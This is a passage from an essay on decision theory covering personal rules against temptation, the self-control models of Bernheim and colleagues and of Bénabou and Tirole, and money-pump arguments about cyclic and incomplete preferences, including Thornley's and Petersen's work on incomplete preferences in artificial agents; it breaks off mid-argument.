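The idea comes from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who compared a person's successive motives to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is imperfect because, as Ainslie notes, a later self has no motive to take revenge on an earlier one. A recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because taking it would make him less confident that he will stay sober in the future, and without that confidence he has little reason to stay sober tonight.

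Ainslie argues that rules work best when there is an obvious line between keeping and breaking them. A smoker can give up cigarettes completely, but a dieter has to eat something and can always argue about how much. Most smokers eventually quit for good, and so do about half of alcoholics, but only about 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. This evidence is only suggestive, since eating differs from smoking in many other ways.

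The rule isn't the only equilibrium. The threat of drinking every night could also support a rule that allows drinking on Saturdays, and drinking every night regardless of the past is itself an equilibrium. Laibson proves that the game between selves in his savings model has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium when the game has a known last period. He had shown in earlier work that it has a continuum of equilibria without a last period, which is the counterpart of the folk theorem for selves.

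In the working-paper version of *Poverty and Self-Control*, Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2013) mention several possible reasons why personal rules need not unravel backwards from the last day of a person's life. For example, the person may not bother to pursue very small gains, or the chance of living another day may keep falling without ever reaching zero.

### Why rules may fail the poor

A threat to behave badly later is only as strong as the damage that bad behavior can do. The published *Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2015) applies this to saving. In its model, a person with present bias divides her wealth between spending and saving. She can't borrow against all of her future income, so her wealth can't fall below a certain level.

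If her bias is so weak that rules can support saving at every level of wealth, or so strong that they can't at any level, wealth makes no difference to whether she can save. In all other cases, they prove that there are two asset levels:

- Below the lower one, no rule can stop her from running her assets down to the floor.
- Above the higher one, some rule allows her to save without limit.

Near the floor, she has little left to squander, so the prospect of a spending spree hardly frightens her, but she has more to lose as her wealth grows. The proof can't rest on this alone, because Bernheim and colleagues found that the worst credible punishment sometimes becomes milder as wealth rises. The two levels may coincide, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem shows that a good rule exists for a rich person, but not that she will follow it.

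In their model, the harshest credible punishment for a lapse is that the person overspends for one more period and then returns to the best rule available. The self that lapses dislikes this prospect, but the self that carries out the punishment enjoys the extra spending and can expect its successors to save.

The model also implies that locking up savings can backfire, because her behavior depends on the ratio of her assets to the floor. Suppose the two levels are three and five times the floor. With assets of 60 and a floor of 10, she has six times the floor and can save without limit. If she puts so much into a locked account that the floor rises to 25, the ratio falls to 2.4, and she will run down everything outside the account. The locked account took away her option of going on a spending spree. She never intended to go on one, but the threat of it had kept her saving, and the account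 removed that threat just as the landlord's clause did for the two shop partners.

Bernheim and colleagues suggest that this might explain why economists have found little demand for such accounts in rich countries. But people who don't foresee their own lapses wouldn't want the accounts either, so low demand is weak evidence for the theory. Bernheim and colleagues think a better account would lock up all of a person's savings until the balance reaches a target, then release everything.

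### Lapses as evidence about oneself

The drinker in the example knows exactly how strong his temptations are. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, instead assume that people are unsure of their own willpower and judge it by what they have done. The following numbers fit their model.

On each day of a weekend, a student can take the day off, which is worth 1, or start a hard assignment. If she starts, she will want to stop in the afternoon. Stopping early is worth 2, while finishing is worth 6.5, minus 2 for the effort. At that point, however, the effort feels like 2.5 to a strong-willed student and 5 to a weak-willed one. Before subtracting effort, finishing is worth 4.5 more than stopping, so if only that day mattered, the strong-willed student would finish and the weak-willed one would stop.

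She learns whether she is strong-willed only when the urge comes. Later she can't recall how strong the urge was, but she may remember what she did. In the morning, a day off is tempting enough to feel worth 2.5, so she starts work only if she thinks she is at least 20% likely to be strong-willed (0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5).

Suppose she begins the weekend at 30% but is in fact weak-willed. Stopping on Saturday afternoon would save her 0.5. But if she remembers the lapse on Sunday, she will conclude that she is weak and take the day off. She will then get 1 instead of the 2 she would get by at least starting. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 0.9 on Saturday, which is more than the 0.5 she would save, so she finishes. She would stop if the chance of remembering a lapse were below 56%. Bénabou and Tirole therefore interpret habits such as recording one's lapses as ways to make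 them harder to forget.

The same fear can make people too strict with themselves. Suppose that one day in ten she has a fever, which raises the burden of finishing to 5. Stopping is then the better choice even by a calm calculation, since finishing yields only 1.5. But if she can't be sure on Sunday that she was really ill, stopping will look like weakness, and a strong-willed student would lose about 2.9 in today's terms as a result. The burden of finishing with a fever is only 1.75 more than finishing seems to be worth at the time, so she works through the fever.

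A rule that excused fevers would not help her, because she could stop on any day and blame a fever afterwards. A rule with exceptions could work if she could reliably remember whether she had been ill and was confident enough to begin with. Bénabou and Tirole use this mechanism to explain workaholics, misers and people with anorexia. To an outsider, such a person seems to care more about the future than the present, but they act this way because they fear caring too little about the future.

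### How the two mechanisms differ

In the model of Bernheim and colleagues, later selves follow a plan that prescribes different behavior after a lapse. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse changes what later selves believe about themselves. Ainslie's writings support both readings. The *Supplement to "Poverty and Self-Control"* (2015) cites his example of someone who goes to bed early every night because one late night would lead to ten more. That person has nothing to learn about himself, so the example fits a deliberate plan better than a change in belief.

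Bénabou and Tirole rejected the repeated-game approach because it allows infinitely many equilibria and relies on threats that a person might call off. Their own model is more definite but can still have up to three equilibria, depending on how the person interprets lapses.

The theories also give different reasons why outside control might weaken self-control. Bernheim and colleagues argue that future control can weaken it, since a locked account limits the damage a spree can do and so gives a person less reason to avoid one. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, past control can also do harm. A child whose parents always made her finish her homework has learned nothing about her willpower, so as an adult she may not dare to test it.

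A lapse can also have lasting effects without either mechanism. In Dong's *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (2025), past consumption of a drug makes the next dose more attractive. The person keeps consumption low while her accumulated use is below a certain level, but a dose that takes her above it leads to permanent heavy use. Later selves respond only to the present state of her body, so they don't need to remember a broken promise. Dong argues that this fits addiction better than a brief punishment does, because real relapses often last. So an outsider who sees a relapse can't assume that the person is carrying out a threat against herself.

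### Why one lapse should lead to another

The philosopher Michael Bratman questioned whether one lapse is a reason to lapse again. Tomorrow the drinker will have the same tastes and face the same kind of hangover whether or not he drinks tonight. If drinking tonight is only a sign of what he will do tomorrow, and not a cause, then abstaining to avoid the sign seems pointless, because it would not change what he does tomorrow.

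Part of the answer is that tomorrow's self already gains 1.3 by drinking, so a lapse only has to remove its reason to abstain, which was that abstaining would keep the rule alive. Nor can the drinker expect that he will abstain starting tomorrow, whatever he does tonight. If that expectation were right, he would drink tonight, and tomorrow's self would drink by the same reasoning, so the expectation would be wrong.

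This shows that it is consistent to treat a lapse as a precedent, but not that anyone has to, since drinking every night regardless is also consistent. Bénabou and Tirole's model addresses the worry about signs and causes more directly. In it, tonight's choice can't change how strong-willed the person is, but she remembers it, and the memory changes what she believes tomorrow and therefore what she attempts.

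Bratman himself explains willpower as sticking to a plan by not reconsidering it, an idea close to resolute choice. Ainslie objects that people often reconsider while fully aware of the temptation and still keep their resolution. In his thought experiment, an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette in front of her then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Abstaining seems worth the effort only if it isn't already settled whether she will smoke in the future.

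The thought experiment makes it plausible that people treat their choices as precedents. It is less effective as a refutation of Bratman, because someone who thinks a resolution is itself a reason to act could say the smoker should refuse the cigarette in both cases.

### Starting afresh

Even if a lapse would set a precedent, the drinker might decide the next day that it didn't count. If the plan is to drink forever after a lapse, the self after a lapse expects −5 from following the plan and 0 from returning to the rule. All the later selves would also prefer to return. Couples have the same problem with feuds, but the drinker doesn't have to persuade anyone else.

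*Reconsideration-proofness* (Kocherlakota, 1996) proposed a test for such plans. A subgame-perfect plan passes the weak version if it is worth the same to the current self after every history, as *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) explains. The reason is the same as for Farrell and Maskin's weak test of renegotiation. A plan passes the strong version if it passes the weak one and no other plan that does so is worth more.

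The threat of permanent drinking fails. A threat of three more nights is better in one respect. It turns a lapse into a four-night spree, which is worth −0.41 to the self that starts it, so it deters the lapse. But the next self has only three nights of drinking ahead, which it values at 0.10, slightly more than abstaining at once, so it doesn't want to call off the punishment it has to begin.

This plan fails Kocherlakota's test too. The last night of a spree is worth 1.3, since the drinker can enjoy it and expect to abstain from then on. So on any evening when he should abstain, he would like to declare that tonight is the last night of a spree and the rule starts tomorrow.

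Abstinence can still pass if drinking comes in degrees. Suppose half as much drinking brings half the pleasure and half the hangover, and the plan is to drink 72% as much each night as the night before, so a man who has abstained goes on abstaining. If he drinks a full amount tonight, he will drink 72% of it tomorrow, 52% the night after, and so on. In today's terms, the later drinking lowers his total by exactly the 1.3 he gains tonight. Each self therefore expects 0 after any history, and no plan with a constant value can do better. Nozawa works through an example of Kocherlakota's with the same structure, in which each self does half as much as the one before.

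A rule supported this way is fragile, because every self is indifferent between keeping and breaking it. If drinking became slightly more tempting than the plan allowed for, the drinker would lapse.

Ainslie answers that people can revise a rule for later occasions, but not for the one at hand. His example, discussed in the supplement, is a man whose rule is to shine his shoes before breakfast. He may change the rule at other times, but if he changes it just before he is due to shine them, he will feel that he has broken it and will trust his other rules less. This restriction rules out the excuse about the last night of a spree.

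It also allows the drinker to cancel the rest of a punishment from tomorrow on, so only punishments that end after one period are safe from revision. The punishments in Bernheim and colleagues' savings model have roughly this form. Judged in advance, the drinker loses only 0.63 from one extra night, too little to outweigh 1.3. If he can revise his plans this freely, he needs some other reason to keep his rule, such as his opinion of his own willpower, which he can't revise by making a new plan.

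### Experiments on bundled choices

The table of sprees also shows that if the drinker had to choose for several nights at once, he would drink if the choice covered three nights or fewer and abstain if it covered four or more. A personal rule works similarly, by making one choice stand for many.

Ainslie thinks such bundling is even more powerful than this model of present bias implies. He prefers a pure hyperbolic curve, which divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay. Suppose a reward of 10 is worth 1 when it is ten days away. Four such rewards, arriving ten days apart with the first ten days away, are together worth 2.15 on his curve, but only 1.11 if their value falls by the same percentage every day. The drinker's bundles work without a hyperbolic curve because his daily discount factor of 0.9 gives later days plenty of weight. Ainslie replies that such patience itself needs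 explaining.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on students in 2001. According to Bénabou and Tirole, they first used auctions to find two sums of money for each student, chosen so that the student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but the larger one in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. The students then chose between the smaller sum now and the larger one six days later, knowing they would face the same choice again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days.

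| Condition | Students who switched to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| They could choose freely each time | 33% |
| The same, but they heard that this choice was the best indication of the later ones | 46% |
| One choice settled all five | 84% |

The 84% is strong evidence that people are more patient when they choose for many occasions at once, but it isn't evidence about personal rules, because the students couldn't lapse later. The comparison between 33% and 46% is a closer test of Ainslie's theory, since the two groups differed only in whether someone had suggested that the choice set a precedent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 33% may include both students who saw the precedent for themselves and some who were nearly indifferent and would have changed their answer anyway. In a version with pizza instead of money, people were also more patient when one choice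 settled all the occasions.

Later tests described by Ainslie support the same conclusion. In 2003 he and John Monterosso let rats choose between a small amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later. When the two were about equally attractive, the rats chose the larger amount more often if one choice settled the next three trials. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so bundling must depend partly on how animals value delayed rewards.

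In 2010 Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues gave students, about half of them smokers, four choices two weeks apart between money in one day and more money in ten days. The smokers became more patient when they made all four choices at once, and also when they were only told that their first choice was the best indication of the later ones. The nonsmokers, who were more patient to begin with, didn't change. The smokers' response to the suggestion is the best support here for the idea of precedents. But none of these experiments shows that people who gave in once then gave in more often because they had broken a rule, which the threat requires.

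### One person or many?

Before a lapse, the drinker with a rule looks much like a single utility maximizer. He abstains every evening, as he planned to, so he passes the same-plan test that he failed without the rule. He also passes the sure-loss test, because no other pattern would be better for every self. A night of drinking leaves the next day's self worse off by 6, and that self can recover at most 1.3 by drinking. An outsider could describe him as having no present bias and a daily discount factor of 0.9.

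That description fails if he loses an option he wasn't using. Suppose he will enter a clinic tomorrow that will make it impossible for him ever to drink again. A lapse tonight then can't lead to later drinking, so tonight's self drinks and gains 1.3, even though he could still abstain tonight and ever after. He therefore violates the contraction condition, which is part of the same-choice test.

After a lapse, the result depends on how long the threatened drinking lasts. If he drinks forever, he fails the same-choice test, because he chooses differently on externally identical evenings, and the sure-loss test, because all of his selves would prefer the abstinence he has given up. His patience hasn't changed, but the outsider might conclude that he has become impatient, since a person without present bias would drink every night only if his daily discount factor were below two thirds. If the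 punishment lasts three nights, he fails only the same-choice test, because any other pattern of drinking would be worse for at least one self. A utility function that describes him both before and after a lapse has to include the state of his rule.

The student's case is different because a lapse gives her information about her own willpower, so giving up on Sunday needn't violate the same-plan test. Her augmented state includes her confidence in that willpower. Two students with the same tastes and talents can therefore behave differently for a long time because one of them remembers lapsing on a Saturday.

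A person can also look consistent without following any rule. Laibson calculates how someone would save if each self planned for later selves' overspending but didn't punish lapses. In his example, this person multiplies next year's payoffs by about 0.59, yet her spending follows the same path as a consistent person's with a discount factor of 0.977. An economist who saw only her spending at a constant interest rate couldn't tell the two apart. Comparing people who face different interest rates would help, because a higher rate leads someone like her to postpone less spending than it would lead a consistent person with the same risk aversion to postpone.

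## Money pumps against an agent that remembers

Because of what happened before, a feuding couple and a drinker who has broken his rule each make different choices in situations that look identical from outside. A trader might be able to exploit this inconsistency. For example, the family of three that voted on one holiday offer at a time paid 30 to get back the booking it started with. But memory can also stop an agent from making a bad trade.

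In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) counts an agent as exploited only if it pays for something it could have kept for free and knows in advance what offers it will face. Without that knowledge, an agent may lose to someone better informed without being irrational.

### Preferences that run in a circle

His opening example adapts one that Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. A new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, but he prefers C to A because C pays much more. The dean sells him C for $20, then B for another $20, then A for another $20. The professor ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

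This professor is myopic, meaning he treats each offer as if it were the only choice he would ever make. A sophisticated chooser predicts his own later choices and works backward from them. He sees that he would buy back A at the end, so accepting B would mean paying $60 for A. He prefers C to that, so he stops after the first trade, having paid $20 for a contract he likes better than the one he had.

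A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out because he adopted it, even when he would otherwise choose differently. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in a 1990 book. If the professor plans to refuse all three swaps and sticks to the plan, he keeps A and his money.

Sophistication is no protection against a different series of offers, which Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. In terms of the contracts, the dean announces three offers and will stop as soon as the professor accepts one:

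1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, for free.
3. Swap A for C, for free.

At the last offer, the professor would take C. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, so he would accept B, which he prefers to C. Refusing the first offer then leads to B, and he prefers A to B even after paying $20. So he pays $20 for A, a contract he could have kept by refusing all three offers. A myopic professor would refuse the first two offers and end up with C for free.

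Some other pumps against sophisticated choosers rely on the questionable assumption that someone who has just made an irrational choice would still trust himself to choose rationally later. This pump avoids that assumption because the sophisticated choice ends the trading immediately.

Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the trader isn't necessary, because if the professor had to pick from all three contracts at once, he would prefer another to whichever one he picked. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. The couple who choose the city only when the sea and the mountains are also available show that a group, at least, can choose this way.

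### Options that can't be ranked

Preferences can be incomplete without being cyclic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who can't rank a six-day beach vacation with her children against a two-month painting course. She prefers seven days at the beach to six, so if she were indifferent between the vacation and the course, a seventh day would make her prefer the vacation, but it doesn't. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the course the same utility as both the six-day and the seven-day vacation. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same argument about pizza toppings.

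Suppose Kay has booked seven days. A travel agent offers to swap them for the course, and then to swap the course for six days. If she is myopic, she has no preference against either swap, so she may accept both and lose a day for nothing. She may also refuse, so the travel agent can't be sure she will lose the day.

Rabinowicz describes a similar agent as undecided between two complete rankings. One ranks the course first, then seven days, then six. The other ranks seven days first, then six, then the course. Each swap improves the outcome according to one ranking, but the two swaps together make it worse according to both. A composite agent would behave like this if two parts with these rankings took turns deciding.

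If Kay is sophisticated, she can't predict what she would do at the second swap. Gustafsson argues that she should therefore be cautious and keep the seven days, since swapping could leave her with something worse but not with anything she prefers. But a cautious Kay loses to another series of offers, which again ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $10 and keep the seven days.
2. Pay $20 and keep the seven days.
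3. Swap them for the course, for free.
4. Swap them for the course and pay $10.

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. At the third, she should therefore take the free course, because waiting might mean paying $10 for it and can't lead to anything she likes better. At the second, she would be choosing between the vacation at a cost of $20 and the free course, so again she might accept or refuse. At the first, if she is cautious, she will pay $10 rather than risk paying $20. She could have kept the vacation for free by refusing all four offers.

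| Offers | Myopic | Sophisticated | Resolute, with a plan to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dean's three paid swaps | Pays $60 and ends with A | Pays $20 and ends with C | Keeps A for free |
| The dean's fee, then free swaps | Gets C for free | Pays $20 to keep A | Keeps A for free |
| Kay's two swaps | May lose a day | Keeps seven days, if cautious | Keeps seven days |
| Kay's four offers | May pay $10 for the course | Pays $10 to keep seven days, if cautious | Keeps seven days for free |

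Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, considers the pump for incomplete preferences less serious than the one for intransitive preferences like the professor's. There is good reason to agree, because the professor has to refuse a contract he prefers in order to escape, whereas Kay never has to act against a preference.

### Whether the past should matter

The pumps that work on sophisticated choosers also need the premise that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes a similar requirement, under which the decision maker "ignores the history in the decision tree". The resolute professor violates separability when he refuses C at the last offer because of a plan he made earlier.

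The economist Peter Hammond made the best-known case for this kind of premise in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He assumes that only consequences matter, so if two decision problems offer the same possible consequences, acceptable behavior must lead to the same consequences in both, however the choices are spread over time. He also requires the agent to behave in the remainder of a problem as it would if that remainder were the whole problem. With some technical assumptions, only agents that maximize expected utility can meet both requirements. Any regret or sunk cost that should affect a decision must be included in the description of the consequences. In later work, Hammond derives much the same axioms from the aim of avoiding regrettable consequences.

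Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) illustrates what this rules out with a lottery of 100 tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First problem, safe option** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **First problem, gamble** | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| **Second problem, safer option** | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
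| **Second problem, gamble** | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first problem and the gamble in the second. Suppose someone with these preferences chooses only after learning that her ticket is not among the first 89. She then faces the same choice in both problems, between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If she ignores the past, she must choose the same way both times, so in one of the problems she goes against her original preference, and she would pay beforehand to commit herself to it.

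Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the premise, arguing that a risk someone has already run can still matter after it has passed. As *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* explains, he derives a person's later preferences from her earlier ones, given the risks she has borne, so she always wants to carry out her plan. In the lottery, she takes the certain million if the first 89 tickets would have paid $1 million, and gambles if they would have paid nothing. In a simpler case, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets the last piece of cake. Once the coin has landed, she has no reason to toss it again, because the loser has already had a fair chance.

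Etchart (2002) also argues that people who don't maximize expected utility can carry out their plans consistently, because the usual arguments against this rely on hidden assumptions that one may drop. Thoma explains the disagreement by asking what the person's ends are. If she cares about the gambles themselves, among other things, ignoring the past will make her depart from her plan, but nobody can show that this is irrational. If she cares only about the outcomes, departing from the plan can be irrational, but she can stick to it without changing her preferences.

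Gustafsson answers a later argument by Thoma, which contrasts two other standards. One judges a person's choices by her preferences among the options still open to her, and the other by her preferences among the options open at the start. Thoma thinks a money-pump argument fails if it needs both standards, because the two can conflict. Gustafsson thinks it can rely on both. If someone's preferences force her to violate one of them, the money-pump argument has succeeded, since people who maximize expected utility never face that conflict. He also accepts that the past can change what an option is worth now, but he thinks Machina doesn't show that its worth can depend on options the person turned down. He considers it the sunk-cost fallacy to treat those lost options as relevant.

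By this distinction, neither spouse in the feuding couple commits the fallacy. Each defects because the other is about to defect, not because of the favors they have missed. They use their history only to predict what the other will do.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the professor sticks to his plan against his own preferences, he is irrational, because those preferences already include everything he cares about. If adopting the plan changes his preferences, he escapes only by giving up his cyclic preferences, which is what the money-pump argument is meant to show he should do. If the plan makes him unable to deviate, he has gained a way of binding himself that the original problem didn't include.

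The professor might instead have a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that this preference should be counted with all the others in the professor's overall ranking of the outcomes. The remaining possibility is that the professor simply cares about keeping his plans or about not being exploited. But by the last offer, his reason for making the plan is gone, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake.

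The sixth version is to follow a plan unless one prefers to deviate. It can't save the professor, who prefers to deviate, but it would save Kay. Gustafsson objects that if Kay doesn't prefer following the plan to deviating from it, it is hard to see why deviating would be irrational.

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier would reject Gustafsson's framing of the question. In their view, a rational person follows whatever way of deliberating serves her concerns best, even if it sometimes prescribes an action that doesn't serve them. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay someone $1 million if she intends tonight to drink, tomorrow, a toxin that would make her ill for a day. She gets the money before she has to drink it. Gauthier and McClennen therefore conclude that she should drink it, because she did well to adopt the plan. Many people find that absurd, although most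 agree that a resolution can be worth keeping against ordinary temptation.

### Never taking less than one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy under which an agent with incomplete preferences never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, Kay can swap the seven days for the course, but she won't then swap the course for six days.

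The policy also protects her against the four offers. If she refuses to pay $10 to keep her vacation, she can't later pay $20 for it, and if she refuses the free course, she can't later pay $10 for it. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer, and she ends up with either the vacation or the course for free.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces such an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose the agent gives up X to choose between Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The policy would force the agent to act against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have given up X.

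Gustafsson's objection to the sixth kind of resolute choice applies here too, since at the last offer none of Kay's preferences requires her to follow the policy. But Thornley is asking what advanced artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires. If designers build the policy into an agent, or training produces it, the agent avoids the loss whether or not each step is rationally justified. The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. Kay may accept six days in place of the course if she never had seven, but not if she gave up seven. She can therefore fail the same-choice test even though she passes the sure-loss test.

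### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley also makes a broader claim, that there are no coherence theorems. He means that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. People who assume such theorems exist often cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which shows that preferences can be represented by an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. That theorem is not about losses or exploitation. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, is about strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

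Gustafsson's book gives an argument for each of the four axioms, though he admits that the one for continuity is only almost a money pump. These arguments depend on premises that someone can reject, including the premise about the past. His arguments for the other three axioms also rely on completeness, so Thornley's policy threatens them as well. It doesn't threaten the argument against circular preferences, which doesn't need completeness.

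One answer to Thornley is that a result with debatable premises can still be a theorem. Hammond proved that his requirements lead to expected utility, so the dispute is over whether advanced agents will meet requirements like his. Some defenders of coherence arguments add that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one could build an equally capable agent with complete preferences. They argue that this agent would often be simpler and wouldn't need Thornley's policy. That may be true, but it doesn't show that training will produce the simpler agent.

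Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns a policy like Thornley's into a formal rule called dynamic strong maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable, and among these it avoids any plan that was worse than another when both were available. The results cover agents whose preferences contain no circle with a strict preference in it, which excludes the professor:

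- Even a myopic agent that doesn't use the new part of the rule can't be forced into a loss if it faces no uncertainty.
- A naive agent, which makes a new plan at every step without asking whether it will keep to it, never ends up with something worse than it could have had. This also holds under uncertainty if the agent's plans don't affect the probabilities of events.
- A sophisticated agent is safe even if its plans do affect those probabilities.
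- A resolute agent is safe simply because it carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start.

The result for sophisticated agents uses Rabinowicz's procedure for cases where backward induction doesn't settle what the agent will do later. The agent solves the problem once for each possible later choice and picks the best solution. Petersen shows this procedure isn't enough without the new rule.

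John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into losses. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that an agent that follows the rule picks one plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. He also suspects that the parts of such an agent could gain by trading with each other in advance.

Petersen replies that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks the course over the vacation today might pick the vacation if it faced the same problem again, and a small improvement to either wouldn't determine which it picks. When the agent faces choices it had never considered, its earlier choices can narrow its later ones, but Petersen proves a limit on how much.

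They partly address different things. Within one run of a known problem, an outsider could describe the agent's remaining choices with a complete ranking, but no single ranking would describe its choices over many runs.

### Parts that hold each other to a plan

Gustafsson's case against resolute choice concerns a single agent whose preferences stay the same. He relies on this when he answers the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argued that the victim of a money pump need not be more irrational than two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Gustafsson replies that the players want different things, while a person's earlier and later selves in a money pump want the same thing. The parts of a composite agent do want different things, so Hedden's defense is available to them.

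They may also have a reason to be resolute that a single agent lacks. The family discussed earlier prefers, by majority, the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the sea. Every year it has a booking at the sea, and a travel agent makes it three offers in this order: keep the sea for a fee, swap it for the mountains for free, or swap it for the city for free. If the members look ahead within each year, they pay the fee, as the sophisticated professor does.

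To keep the sea for free, two members must refuse the city at the last offer. One likes the sea best and will refuse anyway. Suppose another values the city at 3, the sea at 2 and the mountains at 1, and the fee costs each member 0.2. He would gain 1 this year by voting for the city. But if the family responds by paying the fee every year from then on, he loses 0.2 a year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, those losses are worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 today, which is more than he would gain, so he votes against the city. The other members expect this, so the family refuses all three offers.

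An outsider sees the family stick to its plan, although a majority would prefer the city at the last offer. The member with the deciding vote cares only about the future, so he satisfies Gustafsson's premise. The family as a whole doesn't seem to satisfy it, because the outsider looks at one year at a time.

Gustafsson could fairly answer that a family that expects to meet the travel agent every year faces a longer problem than the one in his pump. In a final year, the threat of internal punishment would disappear and the family would pay. In earlier years, the threat would protect the family only against fees that cost each member more than about 0.11 a year. The family would keep paying smaller fees, because losing so little in future years wouldn't outweigh a gain of 1 now.

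### Selling peace to a feuding couple

The same kind of threat can give an outsider something to sell, as in this illustration, which is not a published result. Two spouses play the running game with a discount factor of 0.9 and threaten each other with permanent defection. An outsider spreads a false rumor that one of them has skipped a favor, and both begin to defect. Each now expects 0 instead of 20. If they no longer trust each other enough to resume cooperating on their own, but both trust the outsider to arrange it, each would pay up to 20 for that service. The couple would then be cooperating as before, but with up to 40 less.

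This isn't a money pump by Gustafsson's standard, because the spouses didn't know about the trick. The outsider could also work openly, by offering the husband 17.5 to skip one favor. He would accept, since 3 + 17.5 is more than 20. Next month the outsider could sell the couple a reset for 40, worth 36 today, for a profit of 18.5. But the husband gains 0.5 while his wife loses 21, so the scheme isn't a sure loss for every part.

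Spouses who expect more rumors will pay less for a reset. Suppose one month in ten ends with a rumor, and the outsider always charges as much as the spouses will pay. Cooperation is then worth about 10.5 to each of them instead of 20, so a reset sells for at most 21. If rumors came in more than about 63% of months, cooperation would no longer be worthwhile, and the outsider could not sell resets at all.

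A reset also weakens the threat that keeps the spouses cooperating. If the husband can defect now and pay *p* for a reset next month, he expects

3 + 0.9 × (20 − *p*) = 21 − 0.9*p*

Cooperating gives him 20, so he is deterred only if *p* is at least 1.11. At the full price of 20, the threat is as strong as ever. He would defect at a price of 1, or if his wife, who is willing to pay up to 20, covered the whole cost.

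If both spouses can buy cheap resets, both defect. They would defect again after every reset, so they stop buying them. Gustafsson mentions Etchart's suggestion that competition among exploiters would lower their prices. Here, lower prices would save the couple money on each reset but could destroy the cooperation that makes a reset worth buying.

How much an outsider can charge depends on how wasteful the punishment is. The table shows what each spouse would gain by canceling a punishment that is about to begin:

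| Punishment | Offender's gain | Victim's gain | Most an outsider could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One month of mutual defection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One month of penance | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| A fine of 2, paid to the victim | 2 | −2 | 0 |

With penance, the outsider could charge the offender 3, pay the victim 1 to give up the month of free favors, and keep 2. With a fine, the outsider would have no such profit, because waiving it loses the victim exactly what it saves the offender. A couple that can pay an outsider can usually also pay each other, so they could prevent the outsider from profiting by switching from feuds to fines.

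## Whether the parts will contract their way to one utility function

John Wentworth and David Lorell expect the parts of a composite agent to keep making changes that leave them all better off, as when a couple replaces feuds with fines. They argue that these improvements run out only when the whole has a single utility function, which is the opposite of what Wentworth used to believe.

### Committees with vetoes

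Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that many systems resemble the pizza committee with vetoes, which has no utility function but can't be exploited. If an agent's preferences over finitely many options never run in a circle, some committee of utility maximizers with vetoes has the same preferences. One member is enough if the preferences are complete, but the committee needs at least two if they have gaps.

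Markets were his main example. Suppose Alice and Bob own 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms between them. Alice cares more about peppers, and ranks what she owns by peppers × peppers × mushrooms. Bob ranks what he owns by peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms. An outsider offers this market 70 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, she accepts, because 190 × 190 × 10 is more than 120 × 120 × 20. If Bob owns nearly everything, he refuses, because 190 × 10 × 10 is less than 120 × 20 × 20. The market holds the same goods and gets the same offer in both cases, so no utility function of its total holdings fits both answers.

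The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave two replies. The first was that Wentworth had ranked the wrong outcomes. A market can treat a pepper for Alice and a pepper for Bob as different outcomes, so one should look for a utility function over who owns what.

Wentworth answered that the market has gaps even then. Consider two offers:

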